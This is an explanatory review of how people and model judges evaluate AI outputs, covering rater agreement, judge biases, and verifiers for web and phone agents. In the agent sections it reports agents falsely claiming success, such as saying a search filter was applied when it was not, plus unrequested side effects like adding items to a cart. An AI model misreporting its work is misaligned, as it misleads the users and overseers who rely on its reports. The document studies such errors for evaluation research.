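Wang and colleagues built the same safeguard into their review process. They first had reviewers comment on an annotator's work, but the tasks were so long that reviewers struggled to give complete feedback. They then had each reviewer label the whole attempt before seeing the annotator's labels, and the software highlighted the differences. This takes almost twice as much labour, but it produces independent verdicts for measuring agreement and prevents reviewers from overlooking a disagreement because the annotator's label seemed plausible.

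### Single verdicts and overall impressions

All these measures depend on people judging items one at a time. Asking them at the end how often the system was right would take much less work. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) tested what can influence such an estimate. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs with boxes supposedly drawn by a face detector. The researchers had made the boxes by hand, so they controlled the accuracy. It stayed at 80% for some participants, rose from 70% to 90% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. Everyone saw 18 errors in total. Participants estimated the detector's accuracy after each round.

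About half of the participants also had to correct the boxes. They estimated the detector's accuracy as lower and reported less trust than those who only marked each photograph right or wrong, even when the detector was improving. The researchers suspected that spending time on an error makes it easier to remember. But the people who corrected boxes, unlike the others, had also been told that the detector would learn from their feedback, and they waited 45 seconds between rounds for an update that never happened.

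In their 2026 face experiment, described earlier, Honeycutt and colleagues separated the two explanations by telling some people in each group that the detector was learning and the others that their answers would only go to researchers. What people were told made no significant difference to any measure, so the false promise of learning probably doesn't explain the earlier result. However, the effect of correcting boxes was less clear than before.

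| Effect of correcting boxes | 2020, 153 people | 2026, 107 people |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | Lower (p < 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.050) |
| Trust | Lower (p < 0.01) | No significant difference |
| Perceived change over the session | No significant difference | More negative (p < 0.05) |

The 2026 paper's introduction still calls the difference in perceived accuracy significant, but its results section gives F(1, 103) = 3.71 with a p-value of 0.050. That F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.057, which is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result therefore doesn't support calling the difference significant, though it doesn't rule out an effect of correcting boxes.

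The 2026 experiment is not an independent repeat of the first one, because it reused data from two of the original groups. Correcting errors may well make people somewhat more negative about a system, but it is uncertain how much and in what way, because the two experiments found significant results on different measures.

The evidence is stronger for the drift described earlier, in which estimates of an unchanging accuracy fell for faces and rose for textbook passages. The fall for faces (p < 0.05) did not appear to depend on the group. In the first text experiment, 144 crowd workers all saw the passages in the same order, and their estimates rose after every round. To check whether the order caused the rise, Honeycutt and colleagues repeated the experiment with 94 students and varied the order. The estimates still rose between the first and third rounds.

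The rise was smaller, though. The round accounted for about 17% of the variation in estimates in the first text experiment and 4.5% in the second, compared with 2% in the face experiment. Some of the original rise may therefore have come from the order of the passages, although the participants were different too. The type of feedback did not significantly affect perceived accuracy or trust in either text experiment.

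Counting single verdicts avoids this drift. Suppose someone correctly identifies 95% of the right outputs and 95% of the errors. If a system is right 80% of the time, they would mark 77% of its outputs as right (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). That is slightly too low, but it would be equally low in every round, so it wouldn't create a false trend.

People's overall impressions did follow large changes in accuracy. In the 2020 experiment, people who saw accuracy rise by 20 points reported more improvement than those who saw it stay the same, and those who saw it fall by 20 points reported the least. An improvement of a few points would be much harder to distinguish from the change people reported when accuracy stayed the same.

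## How closely do model judges match people on written responses?

To check a model judge, researchers usually have it rate responses that people have also rated, then compare how often the judge agrees with a person to how often two people agree with each other. If the two rates are about equal, the judge does as well as another human annotator would. Some studies from 2026 found about equal rates, while others found that judges' ratings had little relation to people's. The results depend heavily on what the judge had to decide and whose ratings it had to match.

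### From a prompt to a verdict

A model judge receives a prompt that contains the response, instructions about what to reward, and a format for the judge's answer. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test in which AI agents look for flaws in real proposals to change software such as Linux and Python, includes its full judge prompt. The judge gets a list of criteria and the agent's numbered findings. For each criterion, it picks one of five verdicts: satisfied, contradicted, partly covered, related but not satisfied, or no relevant finding. It also lists up to three relevant findings and justifies its choice in at most 40 words. The agent can word a point differently from the criterion, but the judge must not fill in anything the agent left out, and partial coverage earns no credit.

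Three models each judge every criterion three times. A program then converts "satisfied" to 1, "contradicted" to −1 and everything else to 0, and the median of the nine numbers becomes the criterion's score.

Researchers can also get a score without having the judge write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so if the prompt ends by asking for a score from 1 to 5, the model has a probability P(r) for each score r. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used the weighted average:

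score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

If the model assigns a 20% probability to a 3, 70% to a 4 and 10% to a 5, the score is the weighted average, 3.9. This score can separate two responses that would both have received a 4, and there is no written answer for a program to misread.

For a comparison, the prompt contains two responses and asks which is better. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of model judges, included one prompt that asks only for a preference and another that has the judge first write its own answer to check the responses against.

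### One verdict or many criteria

A judge that gives one overall verdict has to decide which qualities matter and how much. A rubric sets these beforehand by listing separate criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. For example, one SLR-Eval proposal was meant to let a group of programs start together on Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs over many computers. One flaw was that two groups could each take half the processors it needed and then wait for the other forever. For that criterion, the judge only has to decide whether the agent pointed out the flaw.

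Three models drafted the criteria from the discussions in which the software's maintainers had reviewed each proposal, and one of the three merged the drafts. Two researchers then checked all 1,709 criteria and changed or removed 412 of them. Each criterion had to cover a single flaw or decision, make sense by itself and state which near misses earn no credit. Each also has a weight from 1 to 3. If a group of three criteria has weights of 2, 1 and 3, and an agent meets the first and last, its score for the group is (2 + 0 + 3) / 6, or 0.83.

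Rubric scores still depend on opinion, because somebody has to choose the criteria and weights. When three models set the SLR-Eval weights separately, all three agreed on only 48.4% of them. The differences mattered little, since giving every criterion the same weight left the ranking of agents almost unchanged. A more serious limitation is that a rubric can't reward a good point that no expert raised. SLR-Eval neither credits nor penalizes such points. An overall verdict could take them into account if the judge could tell good new points from bad ones.

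### MT-Bench in 2023 and 2026

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made model judges popular. It compared human verdicts with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 on which of two chatbot answers to an open-ended question was better overall. The human verdicts came from 58 experts, who judged answers to a question set called MT-Bench, and from thousands of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

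In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gave 2,391 of the expert comparisons to 21 newer judges. Excluding pairs that people had called a tie, the judges matched the human verdict 78.8% to 85.1% of the time. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 83.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 84.8%. On JudgeBench, where the reference label marks the correct answer instead of the preferred one, the same two models scored 66.7% and 95.6%. Over those two years, models became far better at recognising correct answers but hardly any better at predicting which answer an expert would prefer. Experts agreed with each other only a little over 80% of the time, which left little room for improvement in predicting their preferences.

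Norman and colleagues stress that Cohen's kappa on MT-Bench was only 0.38 to 0.51, and they attribute the gap between kappa and percentage agreement to the correction for chance. That correction explains only part of the gap. If people prefer the first and second answers equally often, chance agreement is about 50%, and the top judge's 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70, not the published 0.51. Ties probably account for the rest. The percentages exclude ties, but the kappas seem to include them, and a judge that rarely declares a tie will miss most of the ties people report.

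### Where judges match people

Two studies from 2026 compared model judges with people on single criteria. For SLR-Eval, two reviewers labeled 28 agents' responses without seeing the judges' verdicts, which gave 852 yes-or-no decisions. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined potentially harmful social behaviour in chatbots, such as flattering users or claiming to have a body. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decided whether a reply broke one rule. Six annotators working in pairs answered the same question about 90 replies, and later about another 180. The table gives percent agreement, with kappa in brackets.

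| Study | Decisions | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLR-Eval | 852 | 89.6% (0.75) | 89.9% (0.74) |
| EUDAIMONIA, first check | 90 | 88.9% (0.76) | 86.7% (0.71) |
| EUDAIMONIA, second check | 180 | 86.7% (0.73) | 82.2% (0.65) |

In both studies, the judge and the people worked from the same narrow written criteria. The SLR-Eval reviewers didn't have to decide whether an agent's critique was good, because the maintainers' discussions had already established which flaws mattered. The task was mostly to compare two pieces of text, which is much easier than finding the flaws. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the three judging models, earned the highest score of any agent when it reviewed the proposals itself, but that score was only 0.447 out of 1, so a model can evidently recognise a point that it would not have raised.

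Equal agreement rates can also hide errors that lean in one direction. The two SLR-Eval reviewers marked 27.7% and 32.3% of the criteria as met, while the panel of nine verdicts marked 22.4%. These shares imply that both reviewers accepted about 211 criteria. The panel rejected 32 of those, or 15%, and accepted none that both reviewers had rejected. It therefore gives agents lower scores than people would. Adding more verdicts from the same models won't correct this, because the errors all lower the score.

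The second EUDAIMONIA check used 20 replies for each of nine rules, and agreement varied widely between rules. On whether a chatbot had invented personal details such as hobbies or a home, the judge matched people 97.5% of the time, and people matched each other 95% of the time. On flattery, the judge matched people only 70% of the time, although people matched each other 90% of the time. Invented details can be identified from the reply alone, but judging flattery also requires deciding how much praise the user's message deserved. The annotators seem to have had a shared sense of how to decide this, which the model did not get from the written rule. Twenty replies are too few for precise figures, but two other judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worse on flattery, at 65% each.

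The conditions also favoured agreement with the judge. Huang and colleagues revised the wording of their rules until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading, and the annotators were members of their research group. Outside annotators might have agreed less with the judge and with each other.

### Where judges and people part ways

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested a broader kind of judgement. GPT-5.4 analysed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three model judges compared its analyses with the Court's own and rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly it had carried out each of four legal steps. The model judges agreed with each other more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. This statistic is similar to kappa, but it works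 for more than two raters and can count 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. Each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share a scoring pattern of their own and can't replace people.

The students' low alpha is partly another case of the kappa paradox, since their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time but clustered near the top of the scale. The same clustering limits how well any judge could do. If one rater has reliability R₁, the average of k raters has reliability

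R_k = k R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) R₁)

and even a perfect judge can expect a correlation of only √R_k with that average. Treating the students' alpha of 0.09 as R₁ gives R₃ = 0.23 and a ceiling of about 0.48. This is a rough calculation, but on that basis the best judge, GPT-5.5, got about two-thirds of the way to the ceiling. The judges may well share a pattern that people lack, but noisy human ratings would lower the correlations too.

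The same judges matched the students 96% to 98% of the time on the yes-or-no question of whether each legal step was present at all. The students answered "yes" about 98% of the time, so a judge that always said "yes" would have done just as well, and the result adds no evidence for narrow criteria. Better evidence comes from an earlier study of answers to Greek bar exam questions, which Raina and colleagues cite. In that study, model judges matched experts only when the judges had detailed rubrics tied to passages the experts had marked.

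Narayanan's study compares one judge with two groups of people on the same responses. It uses SummEval, which contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, generated by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. The table shows the correlation between each pair of raters, using each panel's average score.

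| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A researcher would consider this judge fairly good based only on the expert ratings, but useless based only on the crowd ratings. A stronger judge probably wouldn't match the crowd any better. Across six sizes of the same model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded about 0.05, and the experts couldn't predict the crowd's ratings either.

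The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so they weren't clicking at random. But their scores depended partly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system wrote it. The system explained only about 1% of the variation in their scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. Averaging the crowd's ratings therefore gives a stable number that doesn't help in choosing between systems. Similarly, when annotators rate search results, averaging doesn't remove the misreadings they share.

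Narayanan doesn't identify why the panels differ. Both the people and the procedure were different, because the experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, whereas the crowdworkers rated once and alone. Seeing those scores also helps explain why an expert's ratings correlated with the other experts' at 0.76 on average, well above the judge's 0.55.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers by a very small language model from 0 to 100. Two judges small enough to run on a personal computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and 0.340. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because the nine people's scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average. The judges scored the answers 23 and 10 points too high on average, but they were consistent. When they scored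 each answer three times, they gave exactly the same number every time for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers. Both models are old and weak by late 2026 standards, so their low correlations are weak evidence about current judges. The more lasting result is that a judge can be consistent without agreeing with people. A model that repeats the same calculation can repeat the same mistake, so having it score an answer again doesn't test whether the first score was right.

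### Position, length, style and labels

Model judges differ from people in some predictable ways. The 2023 MT-Bench paper lists response order, response length and a preference for the judge's own writing as sources of bias.

The order in which two responses appear affects which one a model judge picks. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges, each of which compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed the result in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

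The same model can favour the first response in one study and the second in another. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response most of the time on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). But in *BayesJudge* (2026), it favoured the second summary in 273 of the 329 cases in which the order affected its answer. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count a win only if the same response wins twice. Norman and colleagues instead measure how far a judge's share of first-position wins departs from 50%, and the difference is close to zero for several judges. Such a judge can still reverse itself often, because favouring the first response in some pairs and the second in others cancels out. Judging one response at a time against a rubric avoids order effects.

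*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested for length bias by pairing answers with padded versions that were no better. On a scale where zero means no preference, three judges favoured the padded version by 0.24 to 0.44, while a Claude model slightly favoured the shorter one, at −0.12. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, but those answers also differed in quality, so their test could miss a preference that appears when quality is equal. Attempts to remove length bias can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes newer reward models, which score responses during training, that sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

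Judges may also favour writing like their own. One explanation, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) takes from earlier work, is that they prefer text they find easy to predict, as their own usually is. Huang and colleagues tested for this favouritism by having GPT-5.4 rescore the replies that Claude Opus 4.6 had judged. Claude Opus 4.6 found fewer violations than GPT-5.4 in every model, but the difference was 5.6 points larger for models from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The two judges also differed more on well-behaved models from other companies, which explains part of that extra gap. About 4 points remained for the Claude Opus models, either because Claude Opus 4.6 was lenient or because GPT-5.4 was harsh.

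A label in the prompt can also change a judge's score. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) tested judges of systems that decide whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing, for example whether an entry for the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* matches one for the whole film series. The judge saw both entries and the system's decision, "match" or "non-match", and scored from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supported that decision. Changing only the displayed decision moved the score by more than two points in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the judge, data and prompt.

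That isn't necessarily bias, since a good checker should lower its score when a correct decision becomes a wrong one. The direction of the change is more informative, because a judge that follows the evidence should move towards the displayed label in at most about half the cases. Most results were near or below that level, but with a short prompt and nearly identical names in the two databases, the scores moved towards the label in 70% to 80% of cases. Judges seem most likely to rely on the label when the names give them little other evidence. Where the task allows it, the simplest precaution is to hide the label and have the model make the decision itself.

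### Does agreement belong to the judge?

On one reading of this evidence, a good model judge is an adequate substitute for a person. The agreement figures for narrow criteria support this, and so do rankings. Huang and colleagues rescored 29 chatbot versions with three model judges from different companies, and every pair of rankings correlated at 0.96 or higher. Someone who only wants to know which chatbots break the fewest rules would get nearly the same answer from any of the three judges.

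Narayanan offers the other reading, that agreement depends on both the judge and the panel of people. The other studies suggest that it also depends on the task. On the same 180 replies and with the same rules, replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as the judge lowered agreement with people from 82.2% to 71.7%. GPT-5.4 also found unnecessary attempts to prolong the conversation in 79.3% of the replies checked for them, compared with 49.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, so a published violation rate is hard to interpret unless the judge is named. Changing the task can matter even more. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but had one of the lowest scores on JudgeBench.

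The second reading fits the evidence better, though it allows a limited version of the first. A judge that has matched suitable people on a particular kind of criterion can reasonably take over more decisions of that kind. Its record doesn't carry over to other kinds of criteria (from invented hobbies to flattery, for example) or to other groups of people (from experts to ordinary readers).

Developers still have to decide whose ratings a model judge should match. Narayanan shows that SummEval's expert and crowd panels are not interchangeable, but not that the experts were right. A company that wants summaries its readers will like can't assume that the experts share its readers' preferences. It can't rely on the crowd ratings either, because they barely distinguish one system from another. To tell whether any model judge was good enough, the company would need to collect new ratings from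 its own readers and check that those ratings differ between systems.

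## Can a model tell whether a computer agent finished its task?

A computer agent operates websites or apps by clicking and typing. Unlike a summary, which a model judge can read all at once, an agent's trajectory can run to hundreds of steps, and the one screenshot that determines the verdict may be anywhere in it. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, an agent had to report how well an image-captioning model performs. It opened the right research abstract, which gave an improvement of 2.8% on a standard measure, but told the user 6.2%. A judge can catch this error only by comparing the answer with the screenshot of the abstract.

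Agents also sometimes report success when they have failed. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one in the first row but wrote in its notes that it had the right product, and the model judge accepted that claim.

An agent can also usually meet a goal in more than one way. When a user asked which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine, an agent correctly answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia. The script that checked the task accepted only the words "Acadia National Park", so it marked the answer as a failure. The scripts for OSWorld, described earlier, rejected valid results for similar reasons. A model judge can allow for such differences, but it has to decide which ones matter.

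### Did it work, and did the agent do well?

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a product to their shopping cart. The agent finds the product, but the shop requires a login that the user hasn't provided, so the agent reports the problem and stops. The cart is still empty, although the agent did everything it could.

Rosset and colleagues would count this attempt as a failure on outcome, because the user didn't get what they asked for, but a success on process, because the agent acted well in the circumstances. The process score, from 0 to 1, is the share of a rubric's points that the agent earns, leaving out criteria that turn out not to apply. For example, a user might want organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. The criterion about ordinary blueberries then counts only if organic ones are unavailable. The agent loses points for choosing the wrong product,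 giving up after one failed try or making up information, but not for login walls or sold-out products.

Users mostly care about the outcome. Developers also need to know about the process, because a failed outcome doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake or was blocked, for example by a login it had no password for. The two verdicts can differ a lot. Rosset and colleagues used their own model judge to assess a GPT-5 agent on 597 web tasks. The agent succeeded on process in 63.5% of them and on outcome in 39.9%. Blocked agents may not account for the whole gap. A process score of 0.8 counts as a success, so an agent can pass on process despite a mistake that leaves the user without a result.

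People find the process harder to judge as well, as the Browserbase annotators' lower agreement about it suggests.

### AgentRewardBench in 2025

The 1,302 trajectories in AgentRewardBench come from agents built on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which worked on five collections of web tasks. Six researchers who study web agents labeled them. For each trajectory, they answered three questions:

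1. Did the agent's actions achieve the goal?
2. Did it do anything unnecessary that could have unintended side effects?
3. Did it repeat a series of actions without making progress?

The 89.3% annotator agreement mentioned earlier covers only the GPT-4o agent's attempts at WebArena, one of the five collections. The agreement rate for the other four, which include visual puzzles and office software, is unknown.

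Lù and colleagues then tested 12 model judges against the experts' labels. The table shows four of them, along with the scripts that normally check these tasks.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier design using Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No model judge reached 70% precision, so experts considered more than 30% of the attempts each judge passed to be failures. This percentage is a share of the passes, not of the failures, as in the audit of the experts' own labels. If about 27% of the attempts in the test were successes, as in the whole collection, GPT-4o passed roughly 13% of the failures.

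The scripts made the opposite mistake and missed 44% of the successes. Neither kind of error cancels out when researchers compare agents. On WebArena, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 42.3% of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent on 33.3%. The scripts scored Qwen2.5-VL higher, by 29.5% to 25.6%, and so did the GPT-4o judge, by 52.6% to 50.0%. The scripts' and judge's gaps amount to only two or three tasks, but the experts' gap was about seven.

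Many of the judge's errors came from missing details or accepting the agent's claims. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge's output stated that the agent had bought it. In another case, after several failed attempts to apply a search filter, an agent claimed to have applied it, and the judge repeated the claim.

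On the other two questions, 78% to 93% of GPT-4o mini's warnings about repetition were correct, depending on what it saw of the page, but at most 7.2% of its warnings about side effects were correct. A judge can spot repetition from the list of actions alone, but to recognise a side effect it has to work out which actions the task required.

More evidence didn't always help. GPT-4o mini's precision on success was 64.5% with the final screenshot and 62.1% with both the screenshot and a text description of the page. The difference is small, but it suggests that a judge can have the evidence it needs and still fail to use it.

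### How the Universal Verifier works

Rosset and colleagues designed their judge, the Universal Verifier, to find the relevant evidence in long trajectories. Microsoft released it in April 2026. One of their example tasks is to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon.

The verifier writes a rubric from the request before it sees the attempt. Here the criteria were to identify the face wash, find it on Amazon and start the purchase. In early versions, the model wrote and scored the rubric in a single step, and tended to choose criteria that matched whatever the agent had done. It also added requirements that the user hadn't asked for, such as ticket information and web links when the request was to find a concert and songs by its performers.

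Each criterion has to be scored separately so that one mistake isn't penalized twice. One agent had to find the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report that member's net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. The verifier penalized that choice but still gave credit for correctly looking up Timberlake's net worth.

Next, the verifier rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion and keeps the best few for each. In the face-wash attempt, one screenshot scored 10 out of 10 for identifying the product and zero for both Amazon criteria, while the last screenshot scored 10 for the purchase. The model then checks each criterion against its few selected screenshots instead of the whole recording.

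The verifier then scores the agent against the rubric twice, first from the agent's written actions and then with the screenshots. If the two conflict, the verifier goes by the screenshots. In one case, it found this way that the agent had miscopied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron", and deducted a point.

The verifier checks separately for side effects, since nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. For example, one user asked an agent only to compare shipping options for a car part, but the agent added the part to the shopping cart. Finally, the verifier judges whether a reasonable user would consider the task done and lists where the agent went wrong.

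The verifier needed about 65 model calls to judge a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria. It can also repeat the later steps several times and use the median process score and the majority verdict on the outcome, which takes more calls.

### How well does it match people?

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two older judges. WebVoyager's evaluator, from 2024, receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the list of actions. WebJudge, from 2025, receives the actions and a selection of screenshots, but not the final answer, because the agent may have made it up. In earlier tests, each judge had agreed with human ratings about 85% of the time.

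The new comparison used 140 attempts labeled by Microsoft's experts and 106 labeled by the Browserbase annotators. Fara-7B, a small web agent, made all of the attempts. Each cell below gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate, for the outcome.

| Judge | Model | Microsoft labels | Browserbase labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45%, 24% | 60%, 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10%, 44% | 28%, 18% |
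| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22%, 33% | 40%, 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7%, 57% | 26%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1%, 32% | 8%, 31% |

With their original models, WebVoyager wrongly marked at least 45% of failed attempts as successful and WebJudge at least 22%, while the Universal Verifier did so for 1% on one set of human labels and 8% on the other. The verifier's kappa with people was 0.64 on the Microsoft labels and 0.58 on the Browserbase labels. The Browserbase annotators' kappa with each other was 0.53 to 0.57, so Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

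Both sets of labels probably make the verifier look more accurate than it is. Its main designer developed it over dozens of experiments by checking it against the same 140 Microsoft attempts, so the 1% is likely too low for new attempts.

The comparison seems to have used the Browserbase labels that annotators gave after reading the verifier's reasons. The published error rates imply that it counted only about 17 of the 106 attempts as successes. The annotators' agreement figures imply that, before they saw the verifier's verdicts, both agreed that about 30 had succeeded. Afterwards, they agreed on about 17. Nearly all of their changes were from success to failure, which would increase the older judges' false positives and reduce the verifier's false negatives.

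Rosset and colleagues also compared the verifier with the annotators' first verdicts. Its kappa was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the annotators themselves, and it rejected 62% of the attempts they had called successes. After the annotators read the verifier's reasons, its kappa rose to 0.63 and this false negative rate fell to 35%. The first figures probably understate the verifier's accuracy, because the annotators had missed real errors, and the second probably overstate it, because the annotators may have deferred to the verifier.

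The verifier's precision also differed between the two sets. It was roughly 62% on the Browserbase labels, where the verifier passed about 19 attempts and the annotators called about seven of those failures. It was about 99% on the Microsoft labels, where more than half of the attempts were successes.

The choice of judge can greatly change an agent's published success rate. On nearly 600 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% according to the benchmark's own evaluator and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. For a GPT-5 agent, the figures were 90.6% and 71.0%. Nobody checked these attempts by hand, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

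### Judging phone agents

A simpler judge did well on phone tasks. Wang, Gu and colleagues (*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, 2026) collected 931 attempts at tasks in 59 Android apps. Two to four graduate students labeled each attempt. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time, and the students settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers then tested six judging methods, each with five models.

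Their own method gives the model the instruction, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the attempt, then asks for a verdict. With Gemini 3 Flash it was 90.9% accurate, the best result among the 30 combinations of method and model. None of the five more elaborate methods was significantly more accurate with any model. With GPT-5-mini, the method from the SPA-Bench benchmark was 90.6% accurate, compared with 90.8% for the simple method, and used about six times as many tokens (the units in which models process text and images).

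The best judge's 90.9% is its accuracy, while the students' 88.4% is how often pairs of them agreed, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If the students were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, each would have to be right about 94% of the time for pairs to agree that often. The best judge was therefore probably still slightly worse than a typical student.

Four of the models gained between 2.4 and 7.0 points when they saw 48 screenshots instead of only the last one. But the screenshots also have to be legible. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 86.7% when it saw 192 much smaller images with the same total number of pixels.

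Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, built a simulated iPhone with 26 apps that share one fictional user's messages, bookings and bank records. Their judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, reads the whole trajectory and a rubric. On 128 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed with people on 89% of outcomes, with a kappa of 0.77. Four annotators divided the attempts among themselves, so there is no human agreement rate to compare this with.

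The judge also agreed with people less often when rating other agents, on 75% of 32 attempts by Gemini 3 Flash and 81% of 32 by GPT-5.4 Mini. These samples are small, but the lower rates are a reason not to assume the 89% applies to every agent in the benchmark.

A later benchmark, *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), used the same simulated phone but gave the judge more information. Its users leave out details that the agent must find in their history or ask about. For example, one user asks for a table at a Japanese restaurant tomorrow night without saying that it should be for three people at 7:30. An agent that accepts the app's default of two people makes a booking that looks plausible but is for the wrong number of guests. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, is given the intended details and a rubric that covers them. In a sample of 100 attempts, it agreed with human annotators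 on 97.0% of outcomes, with a kappa of 0.94.

Only one person labeled each attempt, so we can't tell from this study how often people would agree with each other either. The high figure still makes sense, because the judge was given the correct party size and mostly had to compare two values, much like the judges that matched written answers to narrow criteria.

### Strict judges and lenient judges

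The judges in AgentRewardBench were mostly too lenient, but several newer ones are too strict. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work from pictures and call software tools directly instead of operating a screen. Three experts labeled 100 attempts, and the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.78. The table compares the judge in that study with two from iOSWorld. Its counts are calculated from the published rates.

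| Judge | Attempts | Successes according to people | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, iOSWorld | 128 | 52 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4, iOSWorld | 128 | 52 | 1 | 27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, MM-ToolSandBox | 100 | 44 | 2 | 12 |

The larger GPT-5.4 rejected more than half of the real successes and had a kappa of only 0.51, so a stronger model from the same company was a much worse judge. Ma and colleagues chose Claude 4.5 Sonnet partly because it made few false positives, and they advise reading their success rates as lower bounds. Their judge passes an attempt only if it meets all five criteria, which makes rejection more likely.

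The procedure can also make a judge lenient. Jang and colleagues tried a version that judged one screenshot at a time and counted a criterion as met if any step seemed to meet it. Under this rule, an agent that selects the right date still gets credit for it after changing the date by accident. This version's verdicts matched people's on only 80% of outcomes, and it credited 188 criteria that people had rejected, compared with 79 for the judge that read the whole trajectory.

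In the Android study, whether the errors were mostly false negatives or false positives depended heavily on the model used as the judge. Wang and colleagues examined the attempts that at least four of the five existing methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of these 48 errors were false negatives, most often because the judge relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were false positives, often because the judge accepted a half-finished task or ignored a condition, such as the requirement that a car park be the nearest one.

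Developers can adjust strictness by combining judges. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and required at least three of the six methods to pass an attempt, precision was 90.0% and recall was 93.3%. Requiring five raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%. The stricter rule may be worse for ranking agents, because across the 30 combinations of method and model, how well a judge ranked the agents was strongly related to its balanced accuracy but not to its precision.

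### Stronger models or better procedures?

Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design, because giving the older judges the same model, GPT-5.2, closed only part of the gap. How much of the gap closed depends on which labels and which older judge are used. The table shows balanced accuracy, calculated from the error rates above.

| Judge | Model | Microsoft labels | Browserbase labels |
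|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 65.5% | 64% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 73% | 77% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 72.5% | 74% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 68% | 72.5% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 83.5% | 80.5% |

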